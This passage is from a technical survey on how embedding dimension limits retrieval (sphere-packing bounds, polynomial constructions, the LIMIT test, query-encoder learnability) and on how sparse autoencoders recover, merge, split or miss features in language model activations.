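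The weights, like the crammed vectors, hold much less than their precision permits. The counting bound allows 16 bits for a 16-bit parameter, but Morris and colleagues measured an average of 3.51. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average to only 3.83 bits per parameter.

If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for much larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly two thousand times as much, so it could memorise only a small fraction of the text word for word. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting text they had not seen.

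## Does embedding size limit what a search system can retrieve?

A search engine can store a vector for each document instead of memorising the documents. In embedding search, an encoder (a neural network that turns text into a vector) gives each document and each query one vector of length 1, called its embedding. The system then ranks documents by the inner product of their embeddings with the query's. The widest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions. Large search systems often use fewer than 1,000, though their collections can contain billions of documents.

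A search system can easily give that many documents distinct vectors, but it also has to rank the right combination of them at the top. In the first section, documents spaced around a circle each had their own position, yet the top two were always neighbours. QUEST, a set of test queries such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", has 325,000 documents and 20 relevant ones per query, which allows about 7 × 10⁹¹ different answers. Its 3,357 queries test almost none of them. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, argue that users can ask for nearly any combination by joining conditions with "and" and "or". They therefore study how many dimensions a system needs so that every possible set of k documents out of m has a query vector that returns it.

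### A lower bound from packing spheres

The margin γ of a query is half the gap in score between its lowest-scoring relevant document and its highest-scoring irrelevant one. Without some margin, rounding or a slight change of wording would upset the ranking. Weller and colleagues prove that if every set of k documents has a query vector of length 1 that returns it with a margin of at least γ, then

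d ≥ log C(m, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(m, k) is the number of sets of k documents out of m. The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space:

1. Take two different sets S and T, and let u and w be the query vectors that return them. Pick a document i that is in S but not in T, and a document j that is in T but not in S. Because of the margin, u·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 2γ and w·(vⱼ − vᵢ) ≥ 2γ, where vᵢ and vⱼ are the documents' vectors.
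2. Adding the two gives (u − w)·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ. The length of vᵢ − vⱼ is at most 2, so u and w are at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin.
4. The large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there are at most that many query vectors, and C(m, k) cannot be larger.

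For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the bound is 12 dimensions when k = 2, 425 when k = 100 and 3,296 when k = 1,000. Weller and colleagues consider 0.1 roughly standard for existing models, and conclude that for large k the requirement can already exceed the embedding sizes in use.

### Returning any k documents in 2k + 1 dimensions

If any positive margin between relevant and irrelevant documents is enough, the number of dimensions needed to retrieve every set of k documents does not depend on the total number of documents. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, describe a construction that Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl published in 1985. It gives each document i a different number tᵢ and the (2k + 1)-dimensional vector (1, tᵢ, tᵢ², …, tᵢ^(2k)). A query vector lists the coefficients of a polynomial, so its inner product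 with a document's vector is the polynomial's value at tᵢ. To retrieve a set of k documents, the polynomial must be positive at their numbers and negative at all the others. This requires at most 2k sign changes, and a polynomial of degree 2k can change sign at any 2k points. Scaling the vectors to length 1 does not affect the signs.

Five dimensions are therefore enough to return any two documents out of a million or a trillion. The sign-rank of a table of queries and documents is the smallest number of dimensions in which exactly the relevant documents get positive scores for each query. If the table contains every set of k documents and there are at least 3k + 1 documents in total, its sign-rank is exactly 2k + 1. The first version of the paper by Weller and colleagues relied on sign-rank alone. The revised version requires a margin because sign-rank does not grow with the number of documents.

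The polynomial construction would not work in practice. For retrieving two documents out of a million, it guarantees a margin of only 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which is too small to resolve reliably with standard 64-bit numbers because they have about 16 significant digits.

### The largest possible margin

Bangachev and colleagues also prove that no arrangement, in any number of dimensions, gives every set a margin noticeably above 1/(2√k) when k is far below m. A short version of the argument compares the average vector of a set's relevant documents with the average vector of the irrelevant ones. The query's inner product with the difference between these vectors is the gap between the two average scores. This gap is at least 2γ, so the difference has length at least 2γ. But when k documents are drawn at random, the squared distance between their average and the average of the whole collection is typically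 at most about 1/k. For some set, the difference between the relevant and irrelevant averages therefore has length at most about 1/√k, so γ can be at most about 1/(2√k).

Perpendicular vectors reach this limit. If every document has its own axis, the query for a set of k relevant documents has the entry 1/√k on each of their axes and 0 elsewhere, so the relevant documents score 1/√k and the others score 0. The table compares the limit with the margin of 0.1 for a million documents.

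| Relevant documents, k | Packing bound at γ = 0.1 | Largest possible margin | Packing bound at that margin | k·ln(m/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.35 | 21 | 26 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.16 | 62 | 115 |
| 100 | 425 | 0.05 | 335 | 921 |
| 1,000 | 3,296 | 0.016 | 1,899 | 6,908 |

In large collections, a margin of 0.1 is impossible once k exceeds about 25. The figures of 425 and 3,296 are valid lower bounds, but they are no guide to how wide embeddings should be, because even a million dimensions would not meet the requirement behind them. At k = 100, a system that must be able to return every set can have a margin of at most 0.05.

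The last column shows how the number of dimensions actually required grows. Bangachev and colleagues prove that on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient for a margin of order 1/√k. The packing bound at the largest margin is too low by a factor of about log k.

The proof that so few dimensions are enough starts from vectors with the largest margin and projects them at random, as in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Preserving every document's score for every query would require order k²·log m dimensions, because there are nearly m^k queries and the errors must stay below about 1/√k. The proof instead projects only the documents and chooses new queries afterwards. A set has a good query if, after the irrelevant documents' vectors are reversed, no weighted average of all the document vectors is too short. Averages of order k vectors approximate all the others, so the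 projection has to preserve far fewer lengths, which reduces the number of dimensions needed by a factor of k.

The freedom to choose queries also explains why this result does not conflict with the k² growth for linear readouts. There, the vector that stores a set had to be a sum of fixed directions, whereas a query vector can point anywhere, including away from irrelevant documents that would otherwise score too high.

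The proof does not give usable embedding sizes. For k = 100 and a million documents, its constants lead to more than a million dimensions, or more than one per document.

### Searching for good arrangements

Weller and colleagues also tested the best case experimentally. A program adjusted the document and query vectors directly, without text or an encoder, until every pair of documents had a query that returned it. They added documents until the program could no longer do this. It first failed at 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 47 documents with 12 dimensions, and 626 documents with 45 dimensions. By fitting a cubic curve to the results, they estimated that it would fail at 500,000 documents with 512 dimensions and 250 million with 4,096. They concluded that even the largest current embeddings cannot represent all combinations of documents in web-scale search.

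This conclusion is wrong for pairs, because much better arrangements exist. The Reed–Solomon construction from the second section, with seven coefficients modulo 19, gives 890 million vectors in 361 dimensions, with overlaps between 0 and 6/19. The query for any two documents is the sum of their vectors, scaled to length 1. Both documents then score at least 0.71 and every other document scores at most 0.45, a margin of 0.13. With six coefficients modulo 61, 52 billion documents fit in 3,721 dimensions with a margin of 0.30, close to the limit of 0.35.

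The program's difficulties came partly from its loss. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same kind of loss, InfoNCE, and got similar results. With a sigmoid loss, the program needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents, and produced larger margins. The sigmoid loss treats each query and document as a separate yes-or-no decision. InfoNCE divides a fixed total among all documents, so increasing one relevant document's share can reduce another's. Bangachev and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for the different results. Their experiment also used no real text, so it does not show which loss is better for training an encoder.

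### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a data set called LIMIT to test real encoders. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Exactly two documents are relevant to each query. All the relevant documents come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly all 1,035 pairs in that group. The table shows recall, the share of relevant documents that a system placed among its top results. The last column shows recall on a small version with only those 46 documents.

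| System | Dimensions | Full version, top 100 | Small version, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embeddings | 3,072 | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embeddings | 4,096 | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| ModernColBERT (several vectors per document) | – | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | – | 93.6% | 97.8% |

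Every single-vector model did better with more of its dimensions, at least up to a point, and Weller and colleagues present the results as demonstrating the limits of embedding size. But recall ranges from 4.8% to 18.9% among three models that all have 4,096 dimensions. The program that adjusted vectors directly also fitted all pairs of the 46 documents into 12 dimensions. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the failures on the small version suggest other weaknesses.

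A simple encoder could solve the test. Suppose each of the 1,850 things that people can like has a random code, as in hyperdimensional computing. A document's vector is the sum of the codes for its person's likes, and a query's vector is the code for the one thing it names. Each person has fewer than 50 likes. In 4,096 dimensions, the estimate from the third section gives at most about a 13% chance that any irrelevant document outranks a relevant one in any of the 1,000 queries. In 1,024 dimensions, about 95% of the relevant documents would still be in the top 100. This encoder can be built without knowing the pairs in the test, because it is in effect keyword search with shorter vectors.

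It would also share the main weakness of keyword search. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score dropped by almost 90%, to below that of most of the single-vector models.

### Why trained encoders fail

Two training experiments by Weller and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is learning. When they trained an encoder on queries like those in LIMIT but about other things, its recall in the top 10 rose from near zero to at most 2.8%. When they trained it on the test queries, its recall reached 98.4% with only 32 dimensions. The encoder could produce suitable vectors for queries it had seen, but it did not learn a rule that worked for new ones.

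Real queries ask for only a small share of all possible sets of documents, so the vectors have even fewer constraints to satisfy. Suppose the documents in QUEST had random codes and each query vector were the sum of the codes for its 20 relevant documents. By the estimate from the third section, about 4,070 dimensions would be enough to rank the documents correctly for all 3,357 queries with 99% probability. But computing these query vectors would require already knowing which documents are relevant.

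Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured the difference between the query vectors that exist and those that encoders produce. They kept an existing encoder's document vectors fixed and, for each query, searched for a vector that scored every relevant document above every irrelevant one. The search used the correct answers, so its recall shows what the document vectors permit. They compared this recall with that of trained query encoders, counting only as many top results as there were relevant documents.

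On nearly all of 20 data sets, the document vectors allowed a recall of at least 95%, even with DistilBERT, a small encoder with 768 dimensions. The main exception was a collection with a median of 529 relevant documents per query. Query encoders rarely exceeded 50% recall on queries outside their training data, and often stayed below 25%. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, the larger encoder reached 98% on its training queries but 25% on new ones. On LIMIT, it learned the training queries perfectly, but its recall on the rest was 7%, although its training had included all 46 relevant documents.

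This is strong evidence that embedding size did not limit these encoders' performance. But the search with known answers had to solve each query only once, whereas an encoder needs a rule that turns any query's words into a good vector, which may require more dimensions. Wikum and colleagues used only one training method, with a form of the InfoNCE loss, and another might generalise better.

Studies by S and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, both cited by Wikum and colleagues, reached similar conclusions about LIMIT earlier in 2026. They attribute the failures to general difficulties in learning and to the growing number of irrelevant documents that can outscore the right ones in a large collection. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from the difference between LIMIT and the encoders' usual training data. Weller and colleagues ruled this cause out because training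 on similar examples barely helped. According to *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (Jayaram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), S and colleagues count it among the main factors.

Learning a query encoder can also be hard in principle. Wikum and colleagues constructed a search task that a small network could solve perfectly, but in which the relevant documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. Changing one keyword can therefore change the answer completely. They proved that any method that learns only from averages over the training data needs exponentially many such averages to beat random guessing. Under certain conditions, this result also applies to the usual way of training networks. Ordinary queries are probably easier to learn, since queries with similar wording usually have similar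 relevant documents.

### The effect of rounding

Search systems often store each entry of a vector with only a few bits, which is called quantisation. Entries can be rounded more coarsely when the margin is larger. Bangachev and colleagues prove that log₂(1 + 8/γ) bits per dimension are enough to keep half of a margin of γ, if the system replaces each vector with the nearest one from a well-chosen list. The formula gives 6.3 bits at γ = 0.1 and 7.3 bits at γ = 0.05. For the polynomial construction with a million documents, it gives about 87 bits for each of the five dimensions, so the construction saves dimensions partly by using more precision.

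Rounding the queries also sets a limit that does not depend on the margin. By the counting argument from the last section, query vectors of b bits can return at most 2^b different sets. Being able to return any 100 documents out of a million takes 1,469 bits, which is 184 dimensions at 8 bits each or 1,469 at one bit each. Systems that round only the documents avoid this limit. Wikum and colleagues also cite Okajima and Yoshida (2026) on further limits from quantisation.

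### Do wider embeddings search better?

In practice, wider embeddings usually improve retrieval, but the gains shrink as the embeddings grow. For *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026), Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues trained encoders from two model families, BERT and Ettin, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters and embeddings of 32 to 28,672 dimensions. On test queries similar to the training data, a smooth measure of error fell as a power law of the embedding size. The fitted curves explained over 99% of the variation for every BERT model, but only 53% for the largest Ettin model on one of the two main tests. On legal questions and descriptions of scientific papers, which differed from the training data, the effect was less predictable, and wider embeddings made the results worse for some tasks.

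These experiments do not isolate the geometric limit. Each encoder first computes vectors of a fixed width, its hidden size, and a linear layer then converts them to the embedding size. Expanding 768 numbers into 12,288 adds no independent directions, so all the embeddings still lie in a space of at most 769 dimensions. Any improvement from making embeddings larger than the hidden size must therefore come from easier training or better use of the same space.

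### Several vectors per document

Some search systems store a vector for every token of a document instead of one for the whole document. ColBERT, which introduced this approach in 2020, finds the best match in the document for each query vector and combines the scores. If a document describes someone who likes 50 things, each can have its own vector, and a query about one of them can score close to 1 whatever the other 49 are. The same query scores about 0.14 if the document has only one vector that is the scaled sum of 50 nearly perpendicular directions.

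This difference may help explain the results on LIMIT. Wikum and colleagues trained ModernColBERT, a model of this kind, on LIMIT, and it reached a recall of 99.8% on new queries. They suggest that comparing individual words directly makes it easier to learn a rule that generalises.

*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) gave the first proof that single vectors cannot always match multi-vector scores in the same space. Suppose each document has up to p vectors, and a single-vector system's averaged scores must agree with the multi-vector system's to within ε. The MUVERA method does this with on the order of p^(c/ε²) dimensions, where c is a constant. Jayaram constructed collections for which any single-vector system needs at least (ε²p)^(c/ε) dimensions, with a different constant c. A month later, Jayaram and colleagues raised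 the exponent in this lower bound almost to MUVERA's 1/ε². An automated system built on Google's Gemini models found that proof, and the researchers checked it.

Both proofs use the fact that the scores of a system with D dimensions form a table of rank at most D. They construct documents whose multi-vector scores follow a logical function of many inputs, and no low-rank table closely approximates those scores. The first proof uses NAND, which is false only when all its inputs are true.

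The result concerns the worst case and uses collections that are far from realistic. With up to 200 vectors per document, the first proof uses 2²⁰⁰ documents. The proof also requires the single vectors to reproduce the scores, while a search system only has to reproduce the ranking. Jayaram shows that when each query has one vector, approximately preserving the order takes fewer dimensions than MUVERA's bound, although the number can still be very large. Multiple vectors are more expressive, but the index has to store p vectors for each document and a search has to compare many more of them.

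### The same limit in output layers

The last layer of a language model performs a similar search, with the final activation vector as the query and the tokens in the vocabulary as the documents. It scores each token by the inner product of the activation vector with that token's output vector. The scores for all texts and tokens again form a table of rank at most d, apart from any constants that the layer adds. By the polynomial construction, 4,096 dimensions are enough for output vectors that let any set of up to 2,047 tokens score highest, although by a tiny margin. Giving every token an exact probability is much harder, because once the scores of d tokens with linearly independent output vectors are fixed, so are all the others. Weller and colleagues point to related work on multi-label classifiers and knowledge-graph models, which also score many items against one vector.

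## What do the limits mean for finding a network's features?

The guarantees in the earlier sections assume that the feature directions are known. Training fits a network's later layers to those directions, but an outside observer has only a large sample of activation vectors. The observer must infer both the directions and the feature values in the sum h = Az from that sample, without knowing how many features there are or how many are present at once.

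### Good reconstruction does not identify the directions

Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their values vary independently with the same normal distribution. The activation vectors then form a round cloud. Any two perpendicular directions reconstruct every vector perfectly and give values that look just as independent, so we can't tell from the data which pair is real. But if only one feature is present at a time, the vectors lie on two lines, which reveal the directions.

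Even when the data is sparse, a search for the sparsest explanation can find the wrong directions. Suppose feature 1 is "city" and feature 2 is "Paris", so feature 2 is present only when feature 1 is. If every feature's value is 0 or 1, the activation vectors are 0, a₁ and a₁ + a₂. The directions a₁ and a₂ explain these vectors perfectly, but so do a₁ and a₁ + a₂. The search picks the second pair because it never needs more than one direction at a time.

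Theory guarantees that features can be recovered under certain conditions. Even when the features' directions are known, their values are certain to be unique only if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, where k is the largest number of features active at once. This condition comes from compressed sensing. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a trained classifier's representation meets the condition if the ideal representation does. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions for finding the directions themselves, including that each data point contains few features, that the directions are nearly perpendicular and that there are at least as many data points as features. The data then determine the smallest set of features that explains them. But this does not provide a fast way to find that set, and finding the best sparse explanation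 is computationally intractable in general.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual practical method is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It learns a list of n directions d₁, …, dₙ, called a dictionary, and processes each activation vector in two steps. The encoder computes a value for each direction:

zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ plus a constant vector. Researchers call the values zᵢ latents because they have not yet been shown to be the network's features. Training adjusts the uᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and the constant vector to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents. This second term is a penalty that keeps most latents at zero.

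This design relies on the assumptions of capacity theory. Making n much larger than d assumes that there are more features than dimensions, and penalising active latents assumes that few features are active at once. The design also gives each feature a single direction and reads it with a single inner product.

The penalty also shrinks the latents' values. If a feature has value 1 and a latent reconstructs it along the feature's own unit direction, training chooses the latent's value z to minimise (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU gives each latent a learned cut-off and leaves values above it unchanged.

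Shi and colleagues report a dictionary with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of those 34 million were ever active. Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, required more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. Its creators warn that many latents probably overlap, so finding 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

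*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a guarantee specifically for SAEs. It applies only if features are so rare that two almost never occur together, the dictionary is large enough, and no two feature directions have positive overlap. The last condition is severe because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy it, for example d opposite pairs. The guarantee therefore covers at most 8,192 features in 4,096 dimensions.

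### What the encoder can read

Garg and colleagues' worst-case bound also applies to ReLU and JumpReLU encoders. Detecting features correctly in every combination with these encoders therefore requires a width that grows roughly with k², compared with k for sparse optimisation. The bound does not directly cover TopK, which compares latents with one another.

An encoder can do worse than sparse optimisation even when only one feature is present at a time. Suppose the directions are again a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and latent 3 must stay off whenever feature 1 or 2 is present, at any strength. Then u₃ cannot have a positive inner product with a₁ or a₂, and b₃ cannot be positive. But a₃ equals 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, so u₃·a₃ cannot be positive either, and latent 3 never turns on. If every feature has strength 1, a cut-off at 0.8 on the inner product with a₃ works. With the same cut-off,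 latent 3 wrongly stays off when feature 3 has strength 0.5 and wrongly turns on when feature 2 has strength 2. Basis pursuit gives the correct answer in all these cases.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the near-linear encoder is not expressive enough to learn the usual solutions of sparse optimisation, the only ones with a practical theory of identifiability. According to Shi and colleagues, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued in 2024 for keeping the simple encoder because the network itself may be unable to use features that take an iterative method to read, but left open whether experiments would support this.

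The typical-case estimate also suggests that encoders have a hard task. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and some SAEs trained on it have 73,728 latents, with 160 active on average. If the active latents were features of equal strength with random directions, interference would typically be 0.26, and a cut-off at 1/2 would produce about 2,100 false alarms. Either far fewer features are present, or their directions and strengths are much more favourable than this estimate assumes, or the encoder misreads many of them.

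### Small dictionaries merge features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with fewer latents than the network has features mixes features together, when ideally it would learn some and ignore the rest. They trained an SAE with one latent on two perpendicular features, where feature 2 occurred in 20% of the cases where feature 1 did and never without it. The latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1.

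This mixture arises because it lowers the squared error. When feature 1 is present, the activation vector is a₁ in 80% of cases and a₁ + a₂ in the other 20%. Rebuilding it along a₁ alone leaves an average squared error of 0.2. Tilting the direction towards a₁ + 0.24a₂ lowers the average to 0.15, because the total error falls more on the rare inputs than it rises on the common ones.

A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because feature 2 never activates the latent unless feature 1 would too. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of feature 2. Features that were merely correlated caused no problem once the dictionary had a latent for each.

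Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "hedging". To look for it in language models, they added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, they compared this shift with the shift along random directions. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but every SAE they tested showed some. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages caused the largest shift in an old latent for "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets.

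### Large dictionaries split and absorb features

A wider dictionary reduces hedging but still allows other errors, such as feature splitting, in which several latents divide one feature among themselves. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from only two clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two latents. More detailed latents therefore do not prove that the network makes finer distinctions.

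In feature absorption, a latent for a general feature fails to activate on some inputs with that feature because a more specific latent represents it instead. In the "city" and "Paris" example, the features have perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂. If the two latents use these directions, an input with both features activates each latent at value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "Paris" latent instead uses a₁ + a₂ scaled to length 1, it can reconstruct the vector alone at value 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the "city" latent no longer activates for Paris. Absorption comes from the training objective and does not require superposition, since it occurs here with perpendicular features.

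An earlier study led by Chanin found an example of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S stayed off for the word "short", and a latent specific to "short" was active instead. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference score for the correct first letter by more than 6 units, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 35% and increased with dictionary size, but these rates depend on hand-set thresholds and were measured only on this spelling task.

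Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation vector on its own, so general latents can't leave gaps for specific ones to fill. In one comparison on Gemma 2 2B, this lowered absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 and explained variance by two percentage points. But the first part is itself a small dictionary, so it is affected by hedging. Chanin and colleagues gave its reconstruction error less weight so that absorption and hedging partly cancelled. This improved several test scores, but not all.

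A latent that merges several features may be correct, because the network itself may have merged them. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues merged features that always occurred together. An observer needs evidence from the network itself to tell whether a merged latent reflects the network or is a mistake.

### The error that remains

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but the gains shrink. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark fitted the share of variance that SAEs left unexplained as

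0.186 + 2.708/n^0.317

The estimated unexplained part is 31% for dictionaries with 16,000 latents and 22% for those with a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. Researchers call this part dark matter. The 18.6% floor is extrapolated beyond the dictionaries tested, so it may not be a true minimum.

The dark matter probably has several causes. Rare features may still lack latents, the encoder may measure features inaccurately, and some of the activation may be dense, so that no short list of directions describes it. Linear functions of the activation vector predicted part of the error, so the error has some structure, and larger SAEs still made large errors on many of the same texts as smaller ones. Interference has not been shown to cause the floor. Shi and colleagues point out that the known bounds on interference concern linear recovery of feature values, and nobody has derived the floor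 from them.

Unexplained variance is also a poor measure of what an observer misses. One SAE used 593 latents for a group around a high-variance direction, although changing the activation along that direction after the first token barely affected the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the output used only two latents for it. Conversely, small errors can matter a lot. When researchers traced how Pythia-70M, a small language model, matches verbs to their subjects, removing the reconstruction errors from the running sum that all layers share severely disrupted the model.

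### Different runs and different dictionaries

If SAEs recovered a unique set of features, two SAEs trained from different random starts should find the same ones. In one test on GPT-2 with 3,072 latents, 94% of the first SAE's directions had an overlap of at least 0.7 with some direction in the second. Another study found that the latents that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that didn't reappear mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they occupied much the same subspaces in each run. This resembles the round cloud of vectors, where the data determine the plane but not the axes.

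Some SAEs vary more. When training considered only the model's final output and not the activation vectors, different runs found different latents.

Changing the dictionary's size also changes the units it finds. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of an existing GPT-2 dictionary. The second SAE explained 55% of their variance with only 2,304 directions, about four active at a time. Many directions in the large dictionary therefore look like combinations of more basic ones, but this does not show that the network uses the more basic ones either.

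### Do learned directions beat random ones?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on artificial activation vectors. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, used about 20 at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all directions were equally common, the TopK design found 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, matched 3 of the 3,200 with an overlap above 0.8. When some directions were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

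This shows that good reconstruction is possible with almost no recovery of the features. However, the percentages may not apply to language models. With 20 random directions in 100 dimensions, interference is typically 0.45, so an encoder would misread many features even if it had the correct directions. The estimate for sums of random codes puts the requirement at about 2,000 dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while restricting what the SAEs could learn. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A second version froze the decoder directions, and a third froze the encoder vectors. The table shows the results for BatchTopK with an average of 160 active latents. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the best one or five latents for a concept, where guessing gives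 0.5. The editing score measures how well changing latents alters one fact about a subject without affecting others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

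One test measures how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. The version kept near its random start scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not proof that an SAE has found meaningful features. They stress that they are criticising the evaluation methods, not SAEs themselves.

The restricted decoder is not entirely random, so the SAE can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction with this restriction has practically no chance of coinciding with a given feature. But it can have an overlap of 0.6 with almost any feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only 0.02. The frozen decoder is a stricter test, and its editing score drops to 0.55. Even its directions contain some information, because Korznikov and colleagues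 drew the ones in the table to match the covariance of real activations.

Shi and colleagues also note that the unfrozen parts still learn. On the other two layers tested, one of them in a different model, all versions have editing scores close to 0.5, so the editing test distinguishes the versions only on the layer in the table. They also report a test on GPT-2 small in which researchers already knew which properties mattered. There, a dictionary with frozen random directions was much worse than trained ones at controlling the model with a few edits.

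Models trained on records of chess games offer another check, because the true state of the board is known. The best SAEs scored 0.48 on a measure of how well latents identify properties of the board, compared with 0.11 for SAEs trained on a network with random weights. Linear probes fitted to the same properties scored 0.98. The SAEs picked up some of what the network had learned, but missed much of what the probes could detect.

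### Features with several dimensions

A sparse autoencoder may sometimes split up a single feature that has several dimensions. Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible if no rotation separates it into two parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be separated because they vary independently, and breeds of dog because they never occur together. The circle of weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B doesn't separate well in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other but doesn't make it zero.

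An SAE could cover the circle's plane with a few latents, but most points would then need two active at once. The sparsity penalty favours many latents that each cover a short stretch of the circle. With n evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, the largest squared error, as a fraction of the vector's squared length, is sin²(180°/n). This is 19% for 7 directions and falls below 1% only at 32, so many latents can represent a single two-dimensional feature.

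Engels and colleagues used this tendency to find the circles. Neighbouring latents on a circle overlap strongly, so they grouped the dictionary's directions by overlap, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked for shapes they could not reduce. They also found circles for the months in both models.

When Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, replacing only the circular part of a layer's activation had most of the effect of replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has clear circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly. Prieto and colleagues offer another explanation for the shape, which is that compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, one for each month, also produces a circle. It is therefore uncertain whether the circle is one feature or several.

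Multi-dimensional features take up more room than single directions, but the number that fit in d dimensions still grows exponentially with d. Engels and colleagues replace the near-orthogonal directions of superposition with near-orthogonal subspaces, where no unit vector in one subspace has an overlap above a tolerance ε with a unit vector in another. They prove upper and lower bounds on how many such subspaces fit.

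For planes, a simple version of both bounds follows from earlier results. Taking two perpendicular directions from every plane gives a set of directions with overlaps of at most ε, so at most half as many planes as directions can fit. For a lower bound, we can draw planes at random. The chance that a fixed direction has an overlap of at least t with a random plane is (1 − t²)^((d−2)/2). Checking eight evenly spaced directions in the first plane is enough, because the direction with the largest overlap lies within 11.25 degrees of one of them. Adding up the chances over all pairs of planes shows that, for d above about 1,000, at least

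½·exp(0.24·dε²) planes

fit, compared with exp(0.25·dε²) directions from the same argument. In 4,096 dimensions with ε = 0.1, this gives about 9,300 planes, compared with 28,000 directions. Subspaces with more dimensions need a larger tolerance. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions typically have a largest overlap of about 0.09, compared with 0.016 for two random directions.

### Spurious connections in the weights

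Finding the features does not yet explain what the network computes with them. For that, researchers also look at how features in one layer affect those in later layers. In many networks, every layer adds its output to a shared running sum, and later layers read from this sum. Transcoders are models like SAEs that imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations, and they make direct connections through this sum easy to calculate. As Shi and colleagues explain, latent i in one layer contributes

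zᵢ × (dᵢ·uⱼ)

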